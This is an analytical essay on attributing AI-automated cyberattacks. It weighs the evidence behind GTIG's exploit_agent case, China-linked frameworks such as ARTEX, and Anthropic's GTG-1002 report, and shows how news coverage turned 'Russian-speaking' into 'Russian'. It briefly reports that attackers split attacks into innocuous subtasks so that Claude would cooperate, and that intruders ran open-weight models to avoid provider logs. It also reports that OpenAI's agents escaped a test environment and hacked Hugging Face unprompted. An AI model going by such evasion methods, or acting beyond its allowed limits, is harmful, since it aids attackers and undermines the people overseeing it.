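The same May report discusses CANFAIL, malware that Russia-linked intruders used against Ukrainian organisations. Its code contains large blocks that do nothing, probably to hide the working code, and comments that describe those blocks as unused. GTIG attributed the comments to the model, inferring that the attackers had asked for filler code and that the model had labelled it.

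GTIG's analysts read comments as traces of a model in May and of a Russian speaker in November. Both readings can be right, even about the same comment. The tests from May would be useful here. If the comments in exploit_agent have the over-explained style of the May exploit, a model probably wrote them, and the use of Russian shows at most that somebody asked for it. If they contain slang, typing errors or shorthand, a person is more likely to have written them, although a careful forger could ask a model for those too.

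In the worked example, language models could shift both rates. They make fluent Russian easy to produce, which raises the share of other operators who have Russian comments on their servers, perhaps from 3% towards 15%. Some Russian speakers may also let a model comment their code in English, which would lower their rate from 60% to, say, 40%. With rates of 40% and 15%, the chance that the operator is a Russian speaker falls to about 53%. These numbers are invented, like the others, but it is hard to see how language models would make Russian text better evidence than it used to be.

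### Why the text is still useful

The location of the comments is a good argument against a false flag. The Lazarus programmers and the GRU put their false clues in malware that would end up on victims' computers, where investigators were bound to examine it. The code for exploit_agent stayed on the attackers' own server, so the owner of a website it attacked would see the incoming requests and perhaps a web shell, but not the comments in the configuration file.

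A forger would have had to expect researchers to find the server. Someone could leave a server open for that purpose, but they would be exposing the attack system, the scripts and the stolen data just to plant a few lines of Russian. Carelessness is a simpler explanation. Rid and Buchanan include "a giveaway comment within the code" among the mistakes that expose intruders, and they observe that the most convincing evidence in their cases generally came from an operator's error.

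This makes staging unlikely, but the code could still be borrowed. A careless operator is, if anything, more likely to have left someone else's comments in place. If planted text accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points in the pessimistic version of the worked example, and borrowed text for the other 10, then ruling out planting completely raises the result from 63% to 72%. That is still well below the 90% the analyst had before considering borrowed text.

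A second clue consistent with the first would help more. Rid and Buchanan call language evidence "relatively easy to fake" but still consider it a worthwhile part of an investigation, and they take much the same view of working hours. In the case against five Chinese army officers, US prosecutors described hackers whose control servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. CrowdStrike, another security company, attributed a campaign to attackers in Russia because they had built most of their malware during Russian working hours.

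In the pessimistic version, with 180 Russian-speaking operators and 105 others, investigators might find a further clue that half of the Russian speakers would leave but only a tenth of the others, such as a password list full of Russian slang. That would leave 90 Russian speakers and about ten others, bringing the probability back to 90%. This works only if the clues are independent. If the operator took both the comments and the password list from the same Russian-language toolkit, the list adds almost nothing. Working hours are more likely to be independent of the comments, because nobody copies them along with code. Faking them also means keeping to another country's schedule for months.

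Investigators usually can't get from a language to a named organisation unless someone makes a mistake. Rid and Buchanan recount how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, began with a hacker who used the name "cpyy" in several break-ins. Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's blogs and an online photo album with a folder labelled "office". The folder included pictures of military hats and of a building that Hartley located in Shanghai, the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. No published account of exploit_agent includes an online name or email address that could start a similar search.

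## The Chinese-linked activity and what it rests on

The exploit_agent server has no reported connection to China. Otto and Markovic both mention Russian-language comments among its contents, but neither mentions Chinese text, a Chinese network address or overlap with a Chinese group. GTIG would have had good reason to publish such a clue, since it would have complicated the inference about a Russian speaker. China comes up in the same GTIG report because of other activity. Otto introduces the China-nexus group as an additional finding, and Markovic discusses it under a different heading, among attackers who use penetration-testing tools.

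A Chinese trace on the server might have been only weak evidence of a Chinese operator. exploit_agent relied partly on locally hosted models, and many of the most popular downloadable models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A Russian speaker who had installed one would also have had Chinese software on the server.

### The framework GTIG reported in November

Markovic and Otto give brief, almost identical accounts of the China-nexus group's own framework, which was probably meant for espionage. Neither names the group, describes what the framework could do or mentions a victim. Both say the group was "building" it, so on their accounts it was unfinished and nobody had yet used it in an attack. exploit_agent, by contrast, had already launched exploits, and its server held stolen data.

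The hedging in these accounts is about the framework's purpose. Neither reporter calls the builder's link to China "suspected", although Markovic uses that word for some espionage groups trying out open-source tools. If Markovic kept GTIG's qualifiers, GTIG may be more certain about the builder than about those groups.

Neither reporter explains the basis for the link to China. GTIG could have found an overlap with a group it already tracks, or it could have seen the developers asking Gemini for help, as it had in an earlier case.

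### The two cases from September

GTIG's September report described two China-linked groups trying to automate their break-ins. One used Gemini to design an automated framework for penetration testing, which normally means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that the framework was meant to observe a target's environment, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks, such as finding which services a machine exposes to the network. According to SiliconANGLE, the group got no further than trying to build the framework, and Google disabled the assets tied to the effort.

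Because Google runs Gemini, it could study a framework that had never been used against a victim. But a request for help with a port scanner doesn't reveal the user's nationality. Google also doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China, so a user there would normally appear to be somewhere else. SiliconANGLE calls the group "alleged China-linked", but neither SiliconANGLE nor Mitchell gives the evidence for the link.

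Mitchell describes the other group as separate and says it worked on a pipeline for exploiting flaws and for the steps an intruder takes after getting in. Cybersecurity Dive says it was an espionage group with a history of targeting governments. The group used a tool that switches between language models to query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, and it used the models to help write exploit scripts and phishing messages tailored to particular people. Spreading the work over three companies' models meant each company might see only part of it.

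The two outlets disagree about how far this group got with the pipeline. Cybersecurity Dive says the group had "built" it, while Mitchell says the group was experimenting with AI development tools to build one. Neither reports a break-in that used the pipeline.

Otto and Markovic don't connect the November group with either of these. If it is one of them, the group with the exploitation pipeline seems more likely, because its project was further along and Google had interrupted the Gemini project. But the Gemini group could have continued with another company's model, and GTIG may have been describing a third group. Three separate groups would suggest that China-linked hackers were taking up the idea widely, but if the November group is one of the earlier two, its activity would be an update on a single project.

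The groups building frameworks have no names in any of these accounts, so outsiders can't follow them from one report to the next, as they can with Basin Castle. Cybersecurity Dive's article mentions Basin Castle as another China-nexus group, which used language models to profile important targets and write malware.

China-linked groups are also finding ways to keep their requests out of a provider's records. SiliconANGLE reported that GTIG had seen suspected UNC6508 activity in which intruders ran open-weight models (models anyone can download) inside cloud systems they had broken into. UNC6508 is an alleged China-linked group that has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions. When intruders run models this way, analysts have to rely on evidence from servers and victims' networks, as GTIG did with exploit_agent.

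### CAIRN and PentAGI

Attackers can use existing frameworks instead of building their own. CAIRN and PentAGI are open-source penetration-testing frameworks that anyone can download, run and change. Otto doesn't attribute the activity GTIG saw with them against the US aerospace organisation and organisations in Asia to anyone. Markovic says the users of a whole family of such tools include financially motivated attackers and suspected China-nexus espionage groups, but doesn't say who uses each tool. This description doesn't show who targeted the aerospace organisation, or whether the same people were behind the activity in Asia.

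The targets are a better clue to who the attackers were than the tools are. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was published four days before GTIG's report and describes autonomous break-ins with CAIRN. Criminals might extort a chip maker or a defence company, but civil-society organisations rarely have much money, and governments often spy on them. This mix of targets suggests espionage more strongly than the French schools and entertainment sites in the exploit_agent case do. It doesn't show which government was interested, and the attackers Unit 42 studied may not be the ones GTIG saw.

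The use of PentAGI hardly narrows down who was responsible. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an advisory from Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, counts more than 700 PentAGI installations reachable from the internet. Many may belong to legitimate testers. More installations will be on private networks, where Talos could not count them.

This problem is older than AI. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy wrote Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a computer's memory, to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. Russian military hackers built a version of it into NotPetya, the destructive malware they released in Ukraine in 2017. NotPetya also used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. An analyst who identified the attacker by the origin of these tools would have blamed France or the United States.

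### Who wrote ARTEX

The developer and users of ARTEX, another open-source framework, are better documented. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026, according to Talos and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) gives the release date as August. It also identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, and links to a Wall Street Journal report as its source.

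According to Talos, the user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. A planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools and record their findings where the other agents can use them. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one from an outside provider.

The developer said ARTEX was for authorised testing within a defined scope. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, he posted a statement denying responsibility for crimes committed with it. The FBI says the code was withdrawn from GitHub the same day, while Greig says only that the developer "eventually" removed it.

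By then it was too late to control who had ARTEX. Within ten weeks, it had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The FBI says people could still get it after the withdrawal through modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. In early November, the security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet.

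The code's withdrawal from public download might help investigators a little. When anyone could download it, having it revealed almost nothing. A rare modified version could connect several intrusions, and whoever sells the paid edition may have customer records. But such a link would lead only to a supplier or a cluster of activity.

### Who has used it

The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, says the wave of attacks using such frameworks began in Asia in September. The two dates are compatible, because a few early attacks could have come before the wave.

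The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes one of the campaigns, by a group called Vapor Panda. "Panda" is the word that CrowdStrike puts in its names for groups it connects to China. Together with the FBI's alert and Greig's article, it shows how varied the users are:

| Activity with ARTEX | Who was responsible, according to published accounts |
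|---|---|
| Theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions | Financially motivated attackers, whom the FBI does not name |
| Attempts against more than 200 organisations, with activity inside the network confirmed at nine | Vapor Panda, a China-linked group, according to The Hacker News |
| Attack on customers of the IT management company ConnectWise | Chinese state-backed actors, according to Microsoft, as Greig reports |
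| Theft of credentials for AI models | "Disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups", according to Amazon, as Greig reports |

The South Korean case shows most clearly why we shouldn't infer who used a tool from who wrote it. A Chinese engineer wrote the tool, and South Korea is an obvious target for Chinese espionage. But the FBI describes a motive without naming a country, and Greig links to a CrowdStrike post on the attacks whose title calls the attacker unknown.

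Amazon's finding shows that good evidence can link an attack to China without linking it to the Chinese state. The groups stole access keys for AI models and used them to run the AI that searched for more keys. In another campaign, attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Amazon called these cybercrime campaigns.

The ConnectWise case is the only one in the table in which a company blamed a state. The FBI's descriptions of the attack's scale differ. The alert says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 of the customers' downstream tenants (separate client accounts). A later copy, republished on 19 November in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that it "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so it would be unwise to cite 2,250 as the number of successful break-ins.

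On who uses ARTEX in general, GTIG, Talos and the FBI are broadly consistent, though they differ in detail:

- GTIG's first long treatment, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), came out on 30 October as guidance for defenders. In Markovic's summary of the November report, ARTEX is one of several tools whose users include criminals and suspected China-nexus spies.
- Talos judges that the users are largely financially motivated criminals and actors with a China nexus. It also found a diverse set of other tools on network addresses associated with ARTEX, which is what one would expect if many unconnected people were using it.
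- The FBI attributes the campaigns to "a variety of malicious cyber actors".

Greig's article on the FBI alert opens with "cybercriminals and nation-states", which is a fair description if one includes Microsoft's finding but is more specific than the FBI's own phrase.

The FBI issued a second notice on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told federal agencies to use for AI.) The notice calls ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. The FBI did not identify the people or groups responsible and announced no arrests, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

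The December notice describes signs that help defenders tell ARTEX apart from other AI tools, such as its name, which may appear in file names. These signs identify only the software, since two unrelated attackers with the same copy could leave the same ones. The notice also lists network addresses but warns that an address may later pass to a harmless user, so anyone who looks one up months after an attack may find the wrong person.

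### How much a Chinese tool says about its user

A tool's origin provides some weak evidence, because programmers who share a language with its author may hear about it earlier and find it easier to use. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that CrowdStrike and the Russian security company Kaspersky have both described attacks in which Chinese-linked hackers used such tools. The tools were ARTEX and a similar platform, CyberStrikeAI.

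Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 attackers are linked to China, and that 30% of those 20 use ARTEX, compared with 10% of the other 80. Six Chinese-linked attackers and eight others would then use it. Finding ARTEX would raise the chance of a link to China from 20% to about 43%, but the attacker would still probably have no such link. As copies spread and other attackers use ARTEX at closer to the same rate, the figure would fall back towards 20%.

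The choice of model is no better as evidence of who the attackers are. The FBI says that Chinese models are the most common on the ARTEX installations attackers control, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. It attributes this to the models' capabilities, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user presents the work as penetration testing. Those qualities would appeal to criminals in other countries as much as to Chinese spies.

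ARTEX takes its objectives in ordinary language and records targets and progress, so an exposed console could show what the user wanted and which language they gave orders in. Comments in the original code would show only the author's language.

A private tool is a much better clue than a public one because few people have it. The framework that GTIG saw under construction could therefore be more useful for attribution than ARTEX. If GTIG knows the framework's code and later finds it on a victim's network, it will have good reason to suspect the group that wrote it, unless someone has leaked or sold it. The same applies to exploit_agent, which neither Otto nor Markovic describes as publicly available, although other people may have copies.

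### Anthropic's attribution of November 2025

Anthropic made a much stronger attribution than GTIG when it reported attempts to break into about 30 organisations with Claude. It said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. People still ran the operation, but Claude automated 80–90% of it, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025).

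Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the attackers got a model with safeguards to cooperate. They divided the attacks into small technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and presented each as a routine request that did not reveal the larger purpose.

Anthropic had access to the attackers' accounts and requests because they were using its model. Such records can show which organisations the users chose, when they worked and what they wanted to steal. This evidence about the people running the attack is harder to get from a tool's code, but it doesn't directly identify a government. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so account details would probably be false or point to another country. A list of espionage targets may also fit several states or a contractor looking for a buyer.

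The public report didn't explain how Anthropic had linked these records to the Chinese state. It also contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that security companies usually publish so that others can search for an intruder. Security researchers criticised this because they could neither look for the attackers on their own networks nor check the attribution.

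Indicators would have helped more with searching for the attackers than with checking the attribution. Anthropic said the attackers relied mainly on open-source penetration-testing tools, whose fingerprints would also have matched much unrelated activity. Network addresses could have let other companies compare the operation with Chinese groups they already tracked, but even a good match would have linked it to the state only if there was already evidence that the earlier group worked for the state. The more serious omission was therefore the reasoning behind the attribution, which Anthropic could have outlined without identifying any victims.

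The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified authorities and industry partners, sharing information where appropriate. This partly answers the criticism, since governments and other companies may have been able to test the attribution against their own intelligence, but it doesn't help a reader who has only the public report. Paul, Weiss also says Anthropic found evidence that the attackers had let others into the operation, so "state-sponsored group" may not describe everyone who took part.

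The attackers' methods are another possible clue. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argues that AI-run hacking benefits attackers who care more about breaking into as many systems as possible than about staying hidden, and expects Western governments to keep to slower, quieter methods. If that is right, a noisy automated campaign is a little less likely to be Western. But a noisy campaign could as easily be Russian as Chinese, or the work of criminals, who often don't mind being noticed once they have what they came for. GTIG also says that the agentic frameworks it saw in 2026 "trade stealth for velocity", and it applies this to criminals' tools as well as spies'.

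Anthropic's claim may well be right, and its access to the attackers' accounts makes high confidence plausible, but outsiders have to take much of the claim on trust. GTIG's claim about exploit_agent is two levels lower in the table of attribution, and outsiders can examine the image of the comments and disagree with GTIG's interpretation.

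## How Politico and other outlets reported the attribution

Most people who heard about exploit_agent in November probably read a news story and never saw GTIG's report or its image of the comments. In many countries, that story was a summary of one by Politico. GTIG had said only that a Russian-speaking threat actor may have "developed and/or operated" the system. Some outlets stayed close to this wording, while others blamed Russians or pointed to Russia.

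### Politico's account

Politico had published its story by the evening of 16 November, when PRO TV Chișinău's *Primul atac cibernetic realizat complet automatizat cu ajutorul AI, raportat de Google* (2026) summarised it in Moldova. The next day Kommersant summarised it in Russia, NEWSru.co.il in Israel and Texty's *Російськомовні хакери здійснили першу повністю автоматизовану ШІ-кібератаку* (2026) in Ukraine. On 19 November The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quoted two passages from it. These accounts are second-hand, but they agree closely enough to show most of what Politico's story contained.

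Kommersant, NEWSru.co.il and Texty link to the story, and the link includes the words "Google says Russian speakers behind", probably the start of its headline. "Russian speakers" is faithful to GTIG, but "behind" is firmer than GTIG's "may have".

Kommersant credits Politico with the detail that the attackers used Russian in a configuration file when setting up keys "for autonomous use". Texty and PRO TV Chișinău describe the evidence as the language of the attackers' technical documentation. All three probably mean the few lines about API keys that Otto describes, but "technical documentation" makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. A reader of Texty could reasonably imagine a manual written for a Russian-speaking team, which would be much harder to dismiss as borrowed code.

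Politico probably also reported that GTIG hadn't blamed a government. NEWSru.co.il writes that Google did not establish which group or state the attackers belonged to, and PRO TV Chișinău writes that Google did not establish that the attackers had acted on orders from Moscow. The two outlets are unlikely to have added such similar caveats independently, although NEWSru.co.il could have taken its version from GTIG's report. Kommersant and Texty left the caveat out.

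Someone who learns only that there is no proof of orders from Moscow may assume that the hackers were in Russia and that the only open question is whether they worked for the state. The NEWSru.co.il version leaves their country open as well. It also differs slightly from Otto's, in which the researchers "stopped short of naming a group or state", because it describes what Google knew and Otto describes what GTIG published.

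Some of the first articles seem to have appeared before GTIG's report. Google's post is time-stamped 17:00 US Eastern time on 16 November, which is midnight in Chișinău. PRO TV Chișinău's article is time-stamped 21:24 that evening. If both time stamps are right, Politico had the findings early, perhaps from a briefing, and the first outlets to retell its story could not check it against the report. Otto's article went up about 50 minutes after Google's post and quotes the report directly.

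Politico's story also mentioned the flaws in PHP and a series of attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems in Europe, some of which had been partly blamed on Iran. PRO TV Chișinău and Texty both repeat this background, but neither reports any connection between it and exploit_agent.

All these articles rely on a single judgement by GTIG. None of the outlets that retold Politico's story reports examining the comments itself or asking an outside expert about them. A reader who saw "Russian-speaking hackers" in newspapers from five countries therefore has no more reason to believe the claim than one who saw it in a single newspaper.

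### The comparison with Hugging Face

Politico contrasted exploit_agent with the breach of Hugging Face that summer. Kommersant wrote that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by themselves and tried to hack Hugging Face, but apparently had no deliberate aim. Texty said that the Hugging Face incident, unlike the one Google described, didn't seem to have been a targeted malicious attack. Otto made the same contrast, so Politico wasn't the only outlet through which it reached readers.

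The claim that exploit_agent was a first depends on this contrast, because AI agents had already broken into a company in July with nobody directing them. Kommersant therefore calls the attack the first fully automated *targeted* one. The Jerusalem Post omits "targeted" and doesn't mention Hugging Face. It writes that no known AI model could previously carry out a cyberattack without human input, which is hard to reconcile with the July break-in.

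*Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026), an article for the French site Journal de l'Économie, describes the difference better than the word "targeted" does. Leclerc treats the earlier cases as laboratory accidents. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and in September AI agents got into US government websites. exploit_agent, by contrast, was "designed on purpose to attack", which is clear from the code and the scripts on the server. The evidence for targeting is weaker, because GTIG inferred an interest in French websites from the victim data, and a person may or may not have chosen them.

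The two cases also raise different questions about responsibility. Nobody had to work out whose agents attacked Hugging Face. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking that summer, according to a CyberScoop headline. The purpose of exploit_agent is clear, but the people behind it are unknown.

### From "Russian-speaking" to "Russian"

Income Magazine, a Romanian business site, and PRO TV Chișinău published almost identical Romanian-language articles under headlines that presented the story differently. Both articles seem to come from the Romanian news agency News.ro. Income Magazine's headline is about "Russian speakers" and uses a verb form that marks the claim as unconfirmed. PRO TV Chișinău's headline adds the sentence "Suspicions point in the direction of Russia."

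That sentence probably came from another Romanian outlet, HotNews.ro, since PRO TV Chișinău credits it and the link to its article contains the same words. Nothing in the text supports the addition. It describes Russian-speaking hackers and then gives the caveat about Moscow. The headline also leaves out whose suspicions these are, so a reader would naturally take them to be Google's.

*Primeiro "sem intervenção humana"* (Gonçalves, 2026), an article on the Portuguese business site Executive Digest, has a headline about a cyberattack "by Russians" that AI conducted autonomously. GTIG made no such claim about nationality. The summary beneath the headline is more careful, as it mentions no nationality and uses a verb form that presents the agents' success as something Google reports.

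Stevenson (2026), in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, published by the conservative US outlet Human Events, went further. The text also attributes to Google the claim that "Russian actors" carried out the attack, and later refers again to "the Russian AI bots". The picture at the top combines Google with Vladimir Putin. The article doesn't mention the Russian-language comments, so readers can't tell that the claim rests on the language of some files.

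Stevenson also writes that Google "identified the hackers on Monday". Stevenson may mean that Google discovered them, but many readers will understand that Google knows who they are. The article accurately quotes the executive summary of GTIG's report, so lack of access to the source doesn't explain the difference.

The phrase "Russian AI bots" describes the software as Russian, although nobody has reported where the models came from. It also leaves out the human operator, the person an investigator would want to find.

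Two Polish articles are more mixed:

- Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* has several headlines for the same article. The one on the page has an AI agent striking "from Russia". In the title for browser tabs, Google "points to Russia and China", and in the one for social media a "Russian agent" strikes France, which sounds like a spy. The text describes a suspected operator who uses Russian, and treats the groups linked to China separately.
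- naTemat's *Żywy haker już niepotrzebny. Google ujawnia nowy rodzaj cyberataku AI* opens by saying that the AI agents behind the attack were "probably from Russia". Further down, the article explains that the only clue is a Russian comment and that GTIG doesn't name the culprits on that basis. It adds that nobody knows whether the Chinese-linked groups are the same people.

The body of the naTemat article has one of the clearest explanations of the evidence in the general news coverage, but it contradicts the article's introduction. It also translates the comment more fully than Otto does, roughly as "enter the keys yourself, here, not in the chat". naTemat interprets this as a command from a person to the AI, which seems unlikely because a model has no keys of its own to enter.

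naTemat reprints a GTIG chart that most of the other articles lack. The chart has seven stages, so the present "Stage 5" is still two short of fully autonomous attacks. Headlines about a "fully automated" attack lost this qualification in the same way as the one about nationality.

The ambiguity of the English word "Russian" may be part of the explanation. It can refer to a language, an ethnic group, a citizenship or a state, so dropping "-speaking" looks like harmless shortening. The Russian language has separate adjectives for these, and Kommersant and NEWSru.co.il used *russkoyazychny*, which refers only to language, in their headlines. Texty used the Ukrainian equivalent. Many people in Ukraine and Israel speak Russian, so readers there also have good reason to know the difference between a Russian speaker and a Russian.

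This doesn't explain every case, since Moldova also has many Russian speakers and PRO TV Chișinău still pointed to Russia. Hostility to Russia doesn't seem to be a good explanation either, because Texty, in a country at war with Russia, kept the distinction that Human Events lost.

### Ten reports compared

In *גוגל* ("Google"), an article for the Israeli news site ynet, Kahan (2026) wrote that Russian speakers had "apparently" operated the system. The quotations in the table are translations, except those from CyberScoop, The Jerusalem Post and Human Events.

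| Outlet | Country | Date | Words for the attackers | Gives the language evidence? | Mentions that GTIG named no group or state? | Mentions China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves, Executive Digest | Portugal | 16 Nov | "Russians" | Not in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary | Not in the headline or summary |
| PRO TV Chișinău | Moldova | 16 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers"; the headline points to Russia | Yes, as "technical documentation" | Partly: no finding of orders from Moscow | No |
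| Otto, CyberScoop | United States | 16 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers" | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a separate group |
| NEWSru.co.il | Israel | 17 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kahan, ynet | Israel | 17 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers"; later "apparently" | Not in the passage on exploit_agent | Not in the passage on exploit_agent | Yes, in citing Chinese press reports |
| Texty | Ukraine | 17 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers" | Yes, as "technical documentation" | No | No |
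| Lazzaroni, Cyberattaque.org | France | 17 Nov | "hackers", "the operator" | No | No | Yes, for Anthropic's 2025 case |
| Kommersant | Russia | 17 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers" | Yes | No | No |
| Stevenson, Human Events | United States | 17 Nov | "Russian actors", "Russian AI bots" | No | No | No |
| The Jerusalem Post | Israel | 19 Nov | "Russian-speaking hackers" | No | No | No |

Three of the ten reports turned a claim about language into a claim about Russians or Russia, though PRO TV Chișinău did so only in its headline and corrected it in the text. The ten reports aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the error was in the coverage overall.

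Only Otto and NEWSru.co.il state in full the caveat about the missing group or state. Five of the ten give the language evidence, which lets readers judge its strength for themselves. The Jerusalem Post correctly uses "Russian-speaking" but gives neither the evidence nor the caveat, so a reader could easily take the term to mean "Russian".

Several outlets also dropped GTIG's "may". The Jerusalem Post states as fact that the tool was "developed by Russian-speaking hackers", and Texty and PRO TV Chișinău do the same. Even Otto, whose account is the most complete of the ten, opens by saying that Russian-speaking hackers carried out the attack and only then explains what the attribution rests on. Kahan keeps some of the doubt with "apparently", as does NEWSru.co.il, which calls the comments "grounds to suppose" that the hackers spoke Russian. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous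 Attacks Has Arrived'*, an Indian article that credits CyberScoop, says the clues "suggested" a Russian-speaking operator, which is more careful wording than CyberScoop's.

Otto is the only one of the ten to describe the China-nexus group that was building its own framework. None of the four outlets that summarise Politico's story mentions China, so Politico may have left that group out. Leaving it out at least kept readers from confusing the two findings. Geekweek's title about Google pointing "to Russia and China" could cause that confusion, because it combines two unrelated activities in one accusation.

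### Stories without a Russian angle

Some outlets didn't mention the attackers' language. Matthews, writing for Newsweek, describes exploit_agent at length without referring to Russia or Russian speakers. This may be the safest choice for a general reader because it can't mislead anyone about the operators' nationality, though it leaves out the only clue to who they are.

French outlets focused more on the victims. Lazzaroni's headline says French sites were in the attackers' sights, and the article doesn't mention the Russian comments. Loupia (2026), *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l'IA trouver et exploiter*, on the technology site Clubic, calls the attackers "pirates", the usual French word for hackers, in its headline, and its summary mentions only their interest in French media and education sites. Leclerc does include the Russian clue, in a subheading about a tool "commented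 in Russian". This is a weaker claim than "Russian-speaking hackers" because it describes the file rather than its author.

Leclerc's main headline makes a different mistake by saying that hackers had "abandoned" (*abandonnée*) an AI that was targeting French sites by itself. Leclerc credits an article by another French site, Les Numériques, and the link to that article has *lâchée* instead. That word can mean "dropped", but here it almost certainly means "let loose". The rewording turned an AI that somebody had set on French websites into one that nobody controlled any more. GTIG reported nothing of the kind, and a reader who believed it might conclude that nobody was left to look for.

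For an Israeli angle, Kahan added that the Iranian hacking group APT42 continues to use AI models. The article presents this as a separate part of GTIG's report, so it doesn't link Iran to exploit_agent.

### The mid-November outages

Google's report came out during a run of technology failures. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The US government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026).

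The Jerusalem Post nevertheless placed the outages directly after its account of exploit_agent, under a subheading suggesting that the failures "may be a result of cyberattacks". Its source is Gil Messing, chief of staff at the Israeli security company Check Point, who questioned the official explanations. Messing expected that "we will uncover evidence showing malicious intent" behind some of the disruptions, which implies that the evidence hadn't yet been found. Check Point sells protection against cyberattacks, so it has an interest in people taking the possibility seriously.

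The article doesn't claim that exploit_agent or Russian speakers caused the outages, but it doesn't explain why it discusses the two subjects together, and it omits the finding that there was no evidence of an attack. A quick reader could easily conclude that Russian-speaking hackers had grounded American flights.

Stevenson makes a similar connection. According to the line under the Human Events headline, Google's warning came during "a slew of technical outages across the US", and Stevenson writes that "some" blame the outages on AI, without naming them. The article then quotes an FBI advisory as though it were about the same threat. The FBI had issued that advisory three days before Google's report, and it is about ARTEX, the framework by a Chinese engineer. Stevenson doesn't tell readers that this is a different tool, so the FBI seems to support a story about Russian bots.

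Nothing GTIG found on the server gives reason to suspect exploit_agent. Its operators seem to have been interested in French websites, and intruders who want to keep their access to a server usually gain little by causing a conspicuous failure. Outsiders can't rule out every connection, but that is true of almost any hacking group active that month.

AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the outages, without an attack. Organisations have been hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and a rushed patch can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patching of this kind, according to the Associated Press.

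Lazzaroni puts the report next to other incidents without misleading readers. The article mentions a data theft at Maileva, a French postal company's brand, which affected 22 million people, and a series of incidents in the French school system. It then states in bold that nothing supports the claim that AI agents carried out those attacks. A similar sentence would have kept the other two articles from misleading readers.

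### Official reactions

None of the articles by Otto, Matthews, Stevenson, Kommersant, NEWSru.co.il, Texty, PRO TV Chișinău or The Jerusalem Post quotes a French, Russian, Chinese or US official on who was behind exploit_agent. The only official statement in any of them is the FBI advisory in Human Events, and it is about other attacks. Officials may have commented elsewhere.

Silence from the Russian government would not be surprising, because it usually responds to hacking allegations by denying them, and GTIG had made none against it. Kommersant would have been an obvious place for a denial, but it attributes the point about the Russian language to Politico and adds nothing further. China had even less to respond to, because GTIG didn't name the China-nexus group or report that the group had attacked anyone with its framework.

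A French statement would be more informative, since the apparent victims are in France. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI publishes information about incidents in one of the affected sectors. Lazzaroni cites its figures on the school system, where incidents affected 25 of 30 regional education authorities between July and September. ANSSI might be able to determine which French sites exploit_agent broke into and compare the traces there with those of attackers it already knows.
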